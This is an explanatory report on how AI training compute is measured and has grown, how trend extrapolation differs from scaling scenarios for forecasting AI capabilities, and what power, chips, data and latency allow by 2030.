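# Reasoning about what happens if AI compute keeps scaling by several more orders of magnitude

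## What is being scaled, and how far has it gone?

In artificial intelligence, compute is the arithmetic that chips carry out to build and run a model. Developers have increased the compute they use in training runs about fourfold a year since 2010. The largest run with a public estimate, for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, used about half a million times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-2 did in 2019. Forecasters want to know what would happen if compute grew by another factor of a hundred or ten thousand.

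The effects of further scaling depend on whether someone can make, pay for and power the machines, and whether the extra compute produces better models. Those models may or may not speed up AI research, and people must find uses for them elsewhere before they change much in the wider world. We have measurements for some of these steps but little more than informed judgement for others. Compute is the best measured, though its figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest.

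### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. These totals are so large that people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so three OOMs are a factor of 1,000.

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training software feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the error. A rule of thumb gives the cost, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from the research institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, explains where it comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations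 per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to the adjustments takes about four more. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI's database lists 3.1 × 10²³. For newer models, text that the model goes through twice counts twice, and if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Compute budgets grow so steeply because compute scales with parameters times tokens, so ten times the parameters and ten times the text require a hundred times the compute.

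Inference compute is the arithmetic used to run the finished model. Inference needs only the forward step, about two operations per parameter per token, so the compute that trained a model like GPT-3 would let it process three times as much text as it learned from. Raw arithmetic is a weaker measure of capacity for inference, because memory and the links between chips matter too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates one-year growth of 4.6-fold in the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone.

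Laboratories also use compute for experiments before a final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated from press projections that OpenAI's research compute, including both experiments and final runs, cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The same article estimated that training Grok 4, a very large model from xAI, cost around $500 million. Even if these figures are well off, a final run at that price is a small part of what a leading laboratory spends on research compute.

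Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from such progress since some reference date. A recent example involves the two phases of training, a long pre-training on general text and a post-training that shapes the model for its tasks. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, most laboratories used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then researchers found post-training techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These techniques made it possible to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold at equal performance, though the figure is rough and varies with the test. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that uses them would count as something like 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute by the standards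 of early 2024. Training compute is a count of physical operations, but effective compute also depends on which performance one decides to hold equal, so a forecast of "three more orders of magnitude" means very different things depending on which measure it uses.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

The table gives the main steps. All the figures come from Epoch AI except the last. Our World in Data, a statistics site that republishes the Epoch AI database, reported that one in December 2026.

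| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 160 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 180,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 110,000 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 260,000 |
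| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 490,000 |

A language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its training compute grows. Laboratories could therefore measure the trend on small runs, project how well a much larger run would do, and fund it with some confidence in the result. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to scale.

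OpenAI used roughly a hundred times more compute for each whole-number version of GPT, up to GPT-4. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, new post-training methods gave better returns than more pre-training, but OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, didn't have time for the experiments and data collection needed to apply them to a very large model. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and it used about four and a half times as much.

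That is a return to growth, but at a slower pace than before. Astra is two versions after GPT-4 and used about 45 times its compute, whereas a hundredfold increase with each version would have made it 10,000 times. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to keep to that pattern. Astra, one version later, used just under that amount. The hardware keeps expanding. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* mentions plans to bring 400,000 online next.

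### Where the estimates come from

Few leading developers now publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. When they know a model's size and how much text it was trained on, they count operations, as in the GPT-3 example. Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the run achieved, typically 30 to 50% for large runs. Epoch AI uses this second method for ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

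We can check Astra's figure of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the same arithmetic. If 100,000 GPUs each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, that much computation would take about 109 days, which is a believable length for a flagship run.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its test scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. These estimates already assume a relationship between scores and compute, so they are no use for studying that relationship, and Epoch AI advises analysts to exclude them from such studies.

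Each entry has a grade, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. Nine times in ten, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. GPT-4's estimate is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, its range runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the upper end exceeds the central estimate for Grok 4. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, since Astra's figure is 1.9 times Grok 4's, which would be within the margin of error even if both estimates had the best grade. These errors matter much less for the total increase since GPT-2, because a factor of 3 is about half an order of magnitude and the increase is nearly six.

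Missing entries are a bigger problem. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable, for instance because they set a new state of the art or had a very large number of users, have no compute figure, and many of the gaps are among the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with OpenAI's best, is absent from that list, and nobody outside the company knows whether its latest runs were smaller or just undisclosed. Astra therefore may not have been the largest run, even though it has the highest estimate in the database.

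### How fast training compute has grown

Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. Most of the growth comes from developers spending more, and a smaller part from better chips.

Other reasonable choices of models and dates give different growth rates. Epoch AI's fit to 428 models, the latest from September 2025, gives 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. For the ten largest training runs at any given time, Epoch AI found growth of 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024 but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, perhaps because early researchers used much less hardware than they could have. For leading language models since 2020, it found about fivefold a year. These estimates range from about 4.2 to 5.3, which is good agreement for data this rough.

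It is less clear whether the rate still holds for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis tested the trend by applying fourfold annual growth from GPT-3, which predicted a largest run of 10²⁵ FLOP by the time of GPT-4. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. The same exercise from GPT-4, at 4.3-fold a year, predicts about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for September 2026. Astra reached little more than a quarter of that, which implies threefold growth a year between the two models. The turn to post-training probably explains some of the shortfall, and undisclosed runs could explain some more. The uncertainty in the estimate of GPT-4's compute is large enough to account for the rest, so the evidence for a slowdown is only suggestive.

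For thinking about further orders of magnitude, an annual rate is less handy than the time that each factor of ten takes:

years per factor of ten = 1 / log₁₀(annual growth)

A factor of ten takes 1.6 years at 4.3-fold annual growth (1/log₁₀ 4.3) and 2.5 years at 2.5-fold (1/log₁₀ 2.5). According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown at the lower rate since 2024. Training runs can outgrow chip sales only as long as developers give single runs a rising share of the chips.

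| Annual growth | Years for ×10 | Years for ×100 | Years for ×10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold (notable models since 2010) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 3-fold (GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 2.5-fold (AI chips sold, since 2024) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.1 |

Annual growth rates that look similar can imply very different timelines. The time needed to scale by four orders of magnitude differs by almost four years between the top and bottom rows.

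### What the largest models can already do

Any scenario that adds compute starts from systems that are already strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. In a security test, it found and used two previously unknown software flaws. It can operate ordinary office and design programs through the screen, and it scores 73% on a test of such work, at around 40 minutes per task. It scores only 41% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The largest known training run also did not produce the best model at everything. In OpenAI's own tables, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beats Astra on a widely used composite index, 65.7 to 61.2.

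Another measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks the model can complete with a given reliability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability on software tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough to be difficult for the model. METR, the evaluation group behind the measure, has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results that November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress is still exponential, but that the models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement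 than on tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

Opinions of the same systems therefore differ. Axios reported that at Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence. Two months later, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. The six included the updated GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two on its capabilities index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of them met its standard for an employee.

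## How does a scenario differ from extending a trend line?

From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. The best models of mid-2025 could handle tasks of about two hours. To reach tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours, the horizon has to double 6.4 more times. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 45 months, so models would reach month-long tasks in the spring of 2029. Extending the trend line this way requires one growth rate and no explanation of why horizons grow.

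Extending a trend line, or trend extrapolation, means fitting a curve to past values and continuing it without modelling what drives it. A scaling scenario describes which capabilities and consequences would follow if compute took a particular path, and explains why. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. Forecasters can extrapolate, work through scenarios or rely on gut feeling, and many combine all three.

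The two methods agree as long as the drivers of the trend behave as they did before. If growth in compute slows in 2028, the extended trend line still gives 2029 for month-long tasks. A scenario in which compute drives the horizon gives a later date, and its author has to specify how much later.

### Three kinds of scenario

Researchers in futures studies have never agreed on what counts as a scenario. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question a user wants to answer. Predictive scenarios are about what will happen, exploratory ones about what can happen, and normative ones about how to reach a chosen target. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who helped invent the method, would not have called a prediction a scenario.

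All three kinds exist for AI. *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is predictive. The group's next large project, *AI 2040*, is normative. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, until 2040. The group calls this scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

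To build the exploratory scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, listed 25 factors that could shape the course of AI and cut them to nine. The nine include whether AI agents speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. Each factor either happens or doesn't, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, and grouped the rest by similarity. The published set has five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to runaway self-improvement.

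Readers who mistake one kind for another draw bad conclusions. The think tank left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models circulate without large-scale misuse because it considered them less useful to policymakers, not because it considered them unlikely. Readers therefore can't estimate the odds of disaster by counting the disasters in its set. Similarly, *AI 2040* won't have failed as a forecast if the two governments never reach a deal, because it doesn't predict one. It does predict that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing decisive.

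FoAM's *Scenario methods* describes how Börjeson and colleagues also divide each kind of scenario in two, with the predictive kind split into forecasts and "what if" scenarios. A scaling scenario is a "what if" scenario, so a reader can accept that its conclusions follow from another ten-thousandfold increase in compute and still think that increase very unlikely.

### The four links

A scaling scenario has four parts, which depend on one another.

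The compute path is how much compute developers have each year and how they divide it between training, experiments and running finished models. The link from compute to capability is a claim about which tasks a model can do when developed with a given amount of effective compute. The link from capability to consequence covers who uses such models, what for, and what changes as a result, whether in output, employment, weapons or politics. Later steps also affect earlier ones. Revenue from capable models pays for more chips, models that write code and run experiments may speed up algorithmic progress, and alarmed governments can restrict both.

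With feedback, the consequences of 2028 alter the compute path of 2029, so an author has to work through the chain from chips to consequences more than once.

METR's trend line plots capability directly against calendar date and leaves out compute, so nobody has to estimate compute to extend it. But if growth in compute drove much of the past improvement, the trend will hold only while compute keeps growing at its old pace, and the chart doesn't show this dependence.

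### Deriving the horizon from compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replace the single line with a compute path and a link from compute to capability. They use four quantities:

- Y, the time horizon at 50% reliability
- C, training compute
- E, experimental compute
- A, the multiplier from algorithmic progress, so that A × C is effective compute

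The horizon depends only on effective compute, through some function F:

Y = F(A × C)

They assume nothing about F at this point except that it is smooth. It follows that

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rates are logarithmic, which is why they add up when the quantities themselves multiply. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. In principle γ could rise or fall as models get larger.

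The next question is where A comes from. They borrow an equation for the production of ideas from growth economics, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. On the right, λ (lambda) measures how much additional experiments help, and β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A turns the speed into a growth rate:

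growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments raise this ratio and past progress lowers it. When A grows too slowly to keep the ratio level, the ratio rises and progress picks up. When A grows too fast, the ratio falls and progress slows. Growth therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means λ × growth of E = β × growth of A, or

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

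With experimental compute growing as quickly as it has, half of any gap from this steady state closes within months.

In this model, algorithmic progress depends on compute too, and if laboratories stopped adding experimental compute, its growth rate would eventually fall to zero. People often assume instead that algorithms would keep improving even if the supply of chips ran out. The model's assumption matters a great deal for the result, because a slowdown in compute then slows the horizon's growth in two ways, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments.

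Finally, they assume that laboratories keep the split between training and experiments constant, so that both grow at the same rate as the total:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (C + E)

The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Since λ and β are fixed numbers, γ must have been constant too. That is only possible if F is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If F stays a power law, the coefficient on compute growth stays fixed, and the horizon's growth rate remains proportional to that of compute. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, which halves it in logarithmic terms, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

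The past data alone couldn't have shown this. Any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a fixed ratio, whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew by about 1.6-fold a year, and someone could draw an equally straight line relating headcount to time horizon. The causal claim comes from the equations, and the data only supply the ratio.

### The test and the forecast

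Whitfill and colleagues could test one part of this, that γ is constant. Models in the same family share their algorithms and differ mainly in size, so A stays fixed. If γ is constant, a plot of horizon against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line with the same slope for every family. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, inferring Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores and measuring Llama's on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels did not (R² = 0.906).

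The fit was worst at the top, where the line levelled off, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters fell as the models got larger. Developers have probably kept that ratio closer to constant across the models METR tracks. Whitfill and colleagues recalculated each model's compute as the amount a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same prediction error. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some of the levelling off remained.

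This is good for a fit across about four orders of magnitude of compute. But it covers only two families of models from 2024, and Whitfill and colleagues don't call it decisive. They add that it doesn't distinguish their model from any other in which γ is constant. Their framework also gives an estimate of 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year, but the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

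To get a compute path for the forecast, they reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research and training compute since 2018, partly from its tax filings, and converted the dollars into FLOP, with some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. After that, they held growth at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterward.

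With the slowdown in compute, the one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033. If compute had stayed on trend, it would have arrived in 2029, the same date that extending the trend line gives. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than on trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. A slowdown delays distant milestones the most, and these matter most in scaling scenarios. For example, if the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was one year away takes two years to reach, and one that was four years away takes eight.

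The levelling off would lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline with compute at the rate their data suggested, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. They conclude that their main forecast understates the delay if returns diminish and overstates it if returns increase.

They state their simplifying assumptions openly. In their model, only experimental compute produces better algorithms, so extra research labour makes no difference, even if AI systems do it. That rules out a loop in which AI researchers keep improving the software on a fixed stock of chips. Human labour matters little. In a version of the model that includes staff, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, provided the staff keeps growing as before. The model also assumes no delay between buying chips and releasing a better AI system. It covers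 capability but not consequences, and it has no feedback, so it is only half of a scaling scenario, though that half is easier to check.

More recent data fit it less well. The horizon rose from about two hours in mid-2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is a sixfold rise in less than a year, while a seven-month doubling time gives a 3.3-fold rise in a full year. Nothing suggests that compute growth sped up to match. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute less than doubled from 2024 to 2025, and that the largest known training runs have grown about threefold a year since GPT-4. Measurement error could explain the mismatch, since the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours and Anthropic doesn't disclose its compute. Algorithms may also have improved faster than experimental compute grew for a while, as the new post-training methods spread.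 The remaining possibility is that γ is rising.

### Which way does the curve bend?

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project explains that his group also models the horizon as a function of effective compute rather than time. He expects growth in both compute and research staff to slow within a few years if AI hasn't automated a good deal of work by then. He agrees with Whitfill and colleagues on both points, but he sees about a 90% chance that the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less additional compute than the one before.

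He gives two reasons. First, an AI will probably beat the best humans at tasks of every length at some point, and its time horizon will then be infinite, which no exponential curve can reach. Second, he thinks going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many separate skills, while an AI that can carry out a 100-year project already has nearly everything it needs for a 500-year one.

The forecast depends heavily on the size of the bend. With γ at 0.45, one doubling of the horizon takes about 0.66 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If each later doubling takes 90% as many orders of magnitude as the one before, the infinite series adds up to 0.66 / (1 − 0.9), or 6.6 orders of magnitude. If each takes 99% as many, the sum is 66. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute gains about 1.15 orders of magnitude a year. The horizon then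 becomes infinite in about six years in the 90% case and nearly 60 years in the 99% case.

No existing data can distinguish 0.9 from 0.99. Lifland says his group's first model used 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable. He says he set the later values mostly from his intuitions about how hard the jumps are, with some weight on fitting the past. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with other intuitions could fit the same history and get 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland called this unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them would extend the same way.

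Two groups using the same variables disagree about whether γ falls, stays level or rises, so their dates differ by years. Anyone who draws a straight trend line also assumes that any change in γ and any change in the growth of compute will cancel out.

### What a trend line does well

A major advantage of a trend line is that anyone can check its predictions without arguing about what they meant. Extending past growth in training compute predicted GPT-4's compute to within about a factor of two and overestimated GPT-6 Astra's by a factor of three to four.

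A trend line also includes the effects of causes that nobody has identified. The horizon trend reflects more compute, better algorithms, better data and the software that lets models use tools, in whatever mixture they occurred. A model with three named inputs includes only those three, so if it leaves out something important, extending the trend line may give better predictions for quite a long time.

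But a missed prediction doesn't show why it was wrong. Astra's shortfall has several possible explanations, with different implications for the next two years. Choosing between them requires thinking about drivers, which is scenario work. In practice the methods overlap. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, a blog post from early 2025, describes steady trends in chips, training runs and benchmark scores as the basis of a scenario, and warns that these trends will break at some point, perhaps in a few years or a few weeks.

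Scenarios are harder to score than trend lines. If compute never follows the path a scenario assumes, the rest of the scenario goes untested, and its author can say so indefinitely. The best an outsider can do is check each link separately. For example, however much OpenAI ends up spending, an outsider can still test whether γ is constant.

### The price of detail

A scenario also becomes less likely with each uncertain claim it adds. If it has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening independently of the others, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the scenario is more likely wrong than right even though each step is likely.

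The steps in a scaling scenario aren't independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities can understate the chance of the whole scenario. Lifland points out that if AI automates coding early, this took less compute and algorithmic progress than expected, and the later steps probably take less as well. If the first step has a 90% chance and each of the other nine has a 97% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 68%. That total can never exceed the chance of the least likely step. The scenario's outcome can be more likely than the scenario itself, because other routes can lead to it.

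Adding details to a scenario can't make it more probable, but people often judge the more detailed version more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, surveyed 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and the average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though that outcome can only happen if the simpler one does. Students made the same error when they judged a deadly flood somewhere in North America less likely than one caused by a Californian earthquake.

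Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman suggests why. They asked students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. About 58% chose the longer description. When the age was that of a different, unrelated man, only 29% did. The error is more common when one detail looks like a cause of the other. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher number raises their estimate for the pair. This is a problem for anyone who writes scaling scenarios, because the scenarios consist almost entirely of plausible causes leading to effects.

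They don't reject scenarios. They think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but mislead when people use them as the main way to assess probabilities. People can overestimate an outcome that follows from one sequence of likely steps, because it is easy to picture, and underestimate an equally probable outcome that could come about in many separate, individually unlikely ways, because it is harder to picture. Lifland ran into a version of this problem. If something bizarre has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any given month doesn't include it. An author who always writes down the most likely month will therefore include no bizarre events, although there is a 52% chance of at least one over two years. In hindsight, Lifland thinks his group should have included more of them.

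### Does detail earn its price?

Lifland accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks specific ones are still worth making because writing them out shows where a view is inconsistent. For *AI 2027*, he and his co-authors tried for some time to write an ending in which humanity slows AI development for long enough to make it safe, with room for error. They couldn't write one that seemed realistic, and he counts that as one of the more useful things they learned.

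AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes an early version of their next scenario, in which the US and China agreed to pause development before either had AI that could outdo human programmers. The writers then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it and changed their actual policy priorities to match. While the proposal was just "a pause with verification", they hadn't had to ask when the verification would be ready.

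The worked case on compute does the same with equations. Whitfill and colleagues wrote down how the time horizon depends on compute, and found a conflict between two extrapolations that are each reasonable on their own. One is that the horizon will keep doubling every seven months, and the other is that OpenAI's spending plans are about right. The conflict isn't visible when the two charts are viewed separately. From about 2028, the two are incompatible unless something other than compute makes up the difference.

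This is a good reply to the charge that detail is decoration, but it doesn't answer Tversky and Kahneman's objection. A story that contradicts itself cannot come true, so removing the contradiction is a real gain. But a consistent story can still be very improbable, and it becomes more convincing as it becomes more consistent. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who guesses at an unknown motive and so strengthens the case by making it more coherent. The AI Futures Project concedes much of this, listing false confidence and fixation on one future among the method's drawbacks and noting that people rate an event as more likely once they have imagined it in detail. A failure to write a plausible story is also weaker evidence than it looks, since it may reflect the writers' political assumptions or the limits of their imagination.

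It makes sense to use detailed scenarios to find out what a belief implies, and to take the probabilities from measured trends where they exist and from explicit estimates for each step where they don't. That only works if readers can tell the measured parts from the invented ones. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* reports that, in the scenarios its author had read, it was often unclear which parts were well founded and which were wild guesses, and that some apparently deep disagreements turned out to be slightly different hunches about details neither side understood. Equations make the guesses easier to find. Whitfill and colleagues have put their model online, so anyone who doubts OpenAI's spending projections can enter a different compute path and see how much the predicted dates change.

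## Could training compute grow another hundredfold or more, and by when?

A training run a hundred times the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded in August 2024, and again in September 2025, that developers could probably reach that size by 2030. Since then, chip production and data centres have grown at least as fast as Epoch assumed. The largest known runs have recently grown more slowly, so it's less certain that any developer will put that much compute into one model.

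### Where the growth comes from

Developers can scale up a training run by buying more chips, buying better ones, training for longer or calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. Switching to 8-bit numbers adds almost no cost, but developers can do it only once, and few shorter formats remain.

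Using more chips has contributed the most to growth in training compute since 2018, followed by longer training runs and then better chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute for leading language models. About three-quarters of that growth, counted in orders of magnitude, comes from higher spending.

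### Four constraints, as they looked in 2024

In August 2024, the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that grew fourfold a year for six more years, it would increase by a factor of 4⁶, or about 4,000, and reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI asked whether power, chip production, data or communication delays would keep developers from reaching that scale by then. For power and chips, it assumed a single run could get only 10 to 40% of the supply.

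| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power looked likely to be the first limit. Epoch AI based its estimate of demand on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But chips should be four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic should halve the power needed, and training for three times as long would cut it to a third. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much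 power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts, which is more than almost any American power station can produce.

The supply estimate is rougher. US data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of this and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts. It could spread the run over many sites, because they only have to exchange results after each large batch of text. Building more power stations is affordable, at perhaps 40% of the cost of the chips, but the grid is slow to expand. New transmission lines take about ten years, and connecting a new power station was taking five.

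Chip production depends on a few steps that factories can't expand quickly. In 2024 the most limiting were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and making that memory. Silicon wafers weren't scarce, since TSMC, which makes the H100, needed only about 5% of the relevant production lines for that year's H100s. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100% a year. Its middle estimate was that one developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

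Data limits the size of a run because a larger model needs more text to train on efficiently. Epoch AI used the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, this means

training compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which by this formula supports a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Pictures and video might add as much again or far more, depending on how many tokens an image is worth. The formula squares the token total, which magnifies that uncertainty, and the resulting estimates span more than three orders of magnitude. They exclude synthetic data (text that models write themselves), which Epoch AI thought could remove the limit while roughly doubling the compute needed per model.

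The last constraint is time. A language model is a stack of layers that must run in order. Chips also have to exchange results within each layer, so a batch takes at least about 120 microseconds per layer, however many chips are used. Beyond a certain size, larger batches improve the model little more than smaller ones do. For example, a model with 700 trillion parameters needs 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, or about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens each. Finishing in nine months allows only a tenth of a second per batch, which is enough for roughly 800 layers. That run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, and going much further would require faster connections or a different design.

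Taking the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It did not firmly predict that anyone would pay for one, because the cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The 2025 update and the record so far

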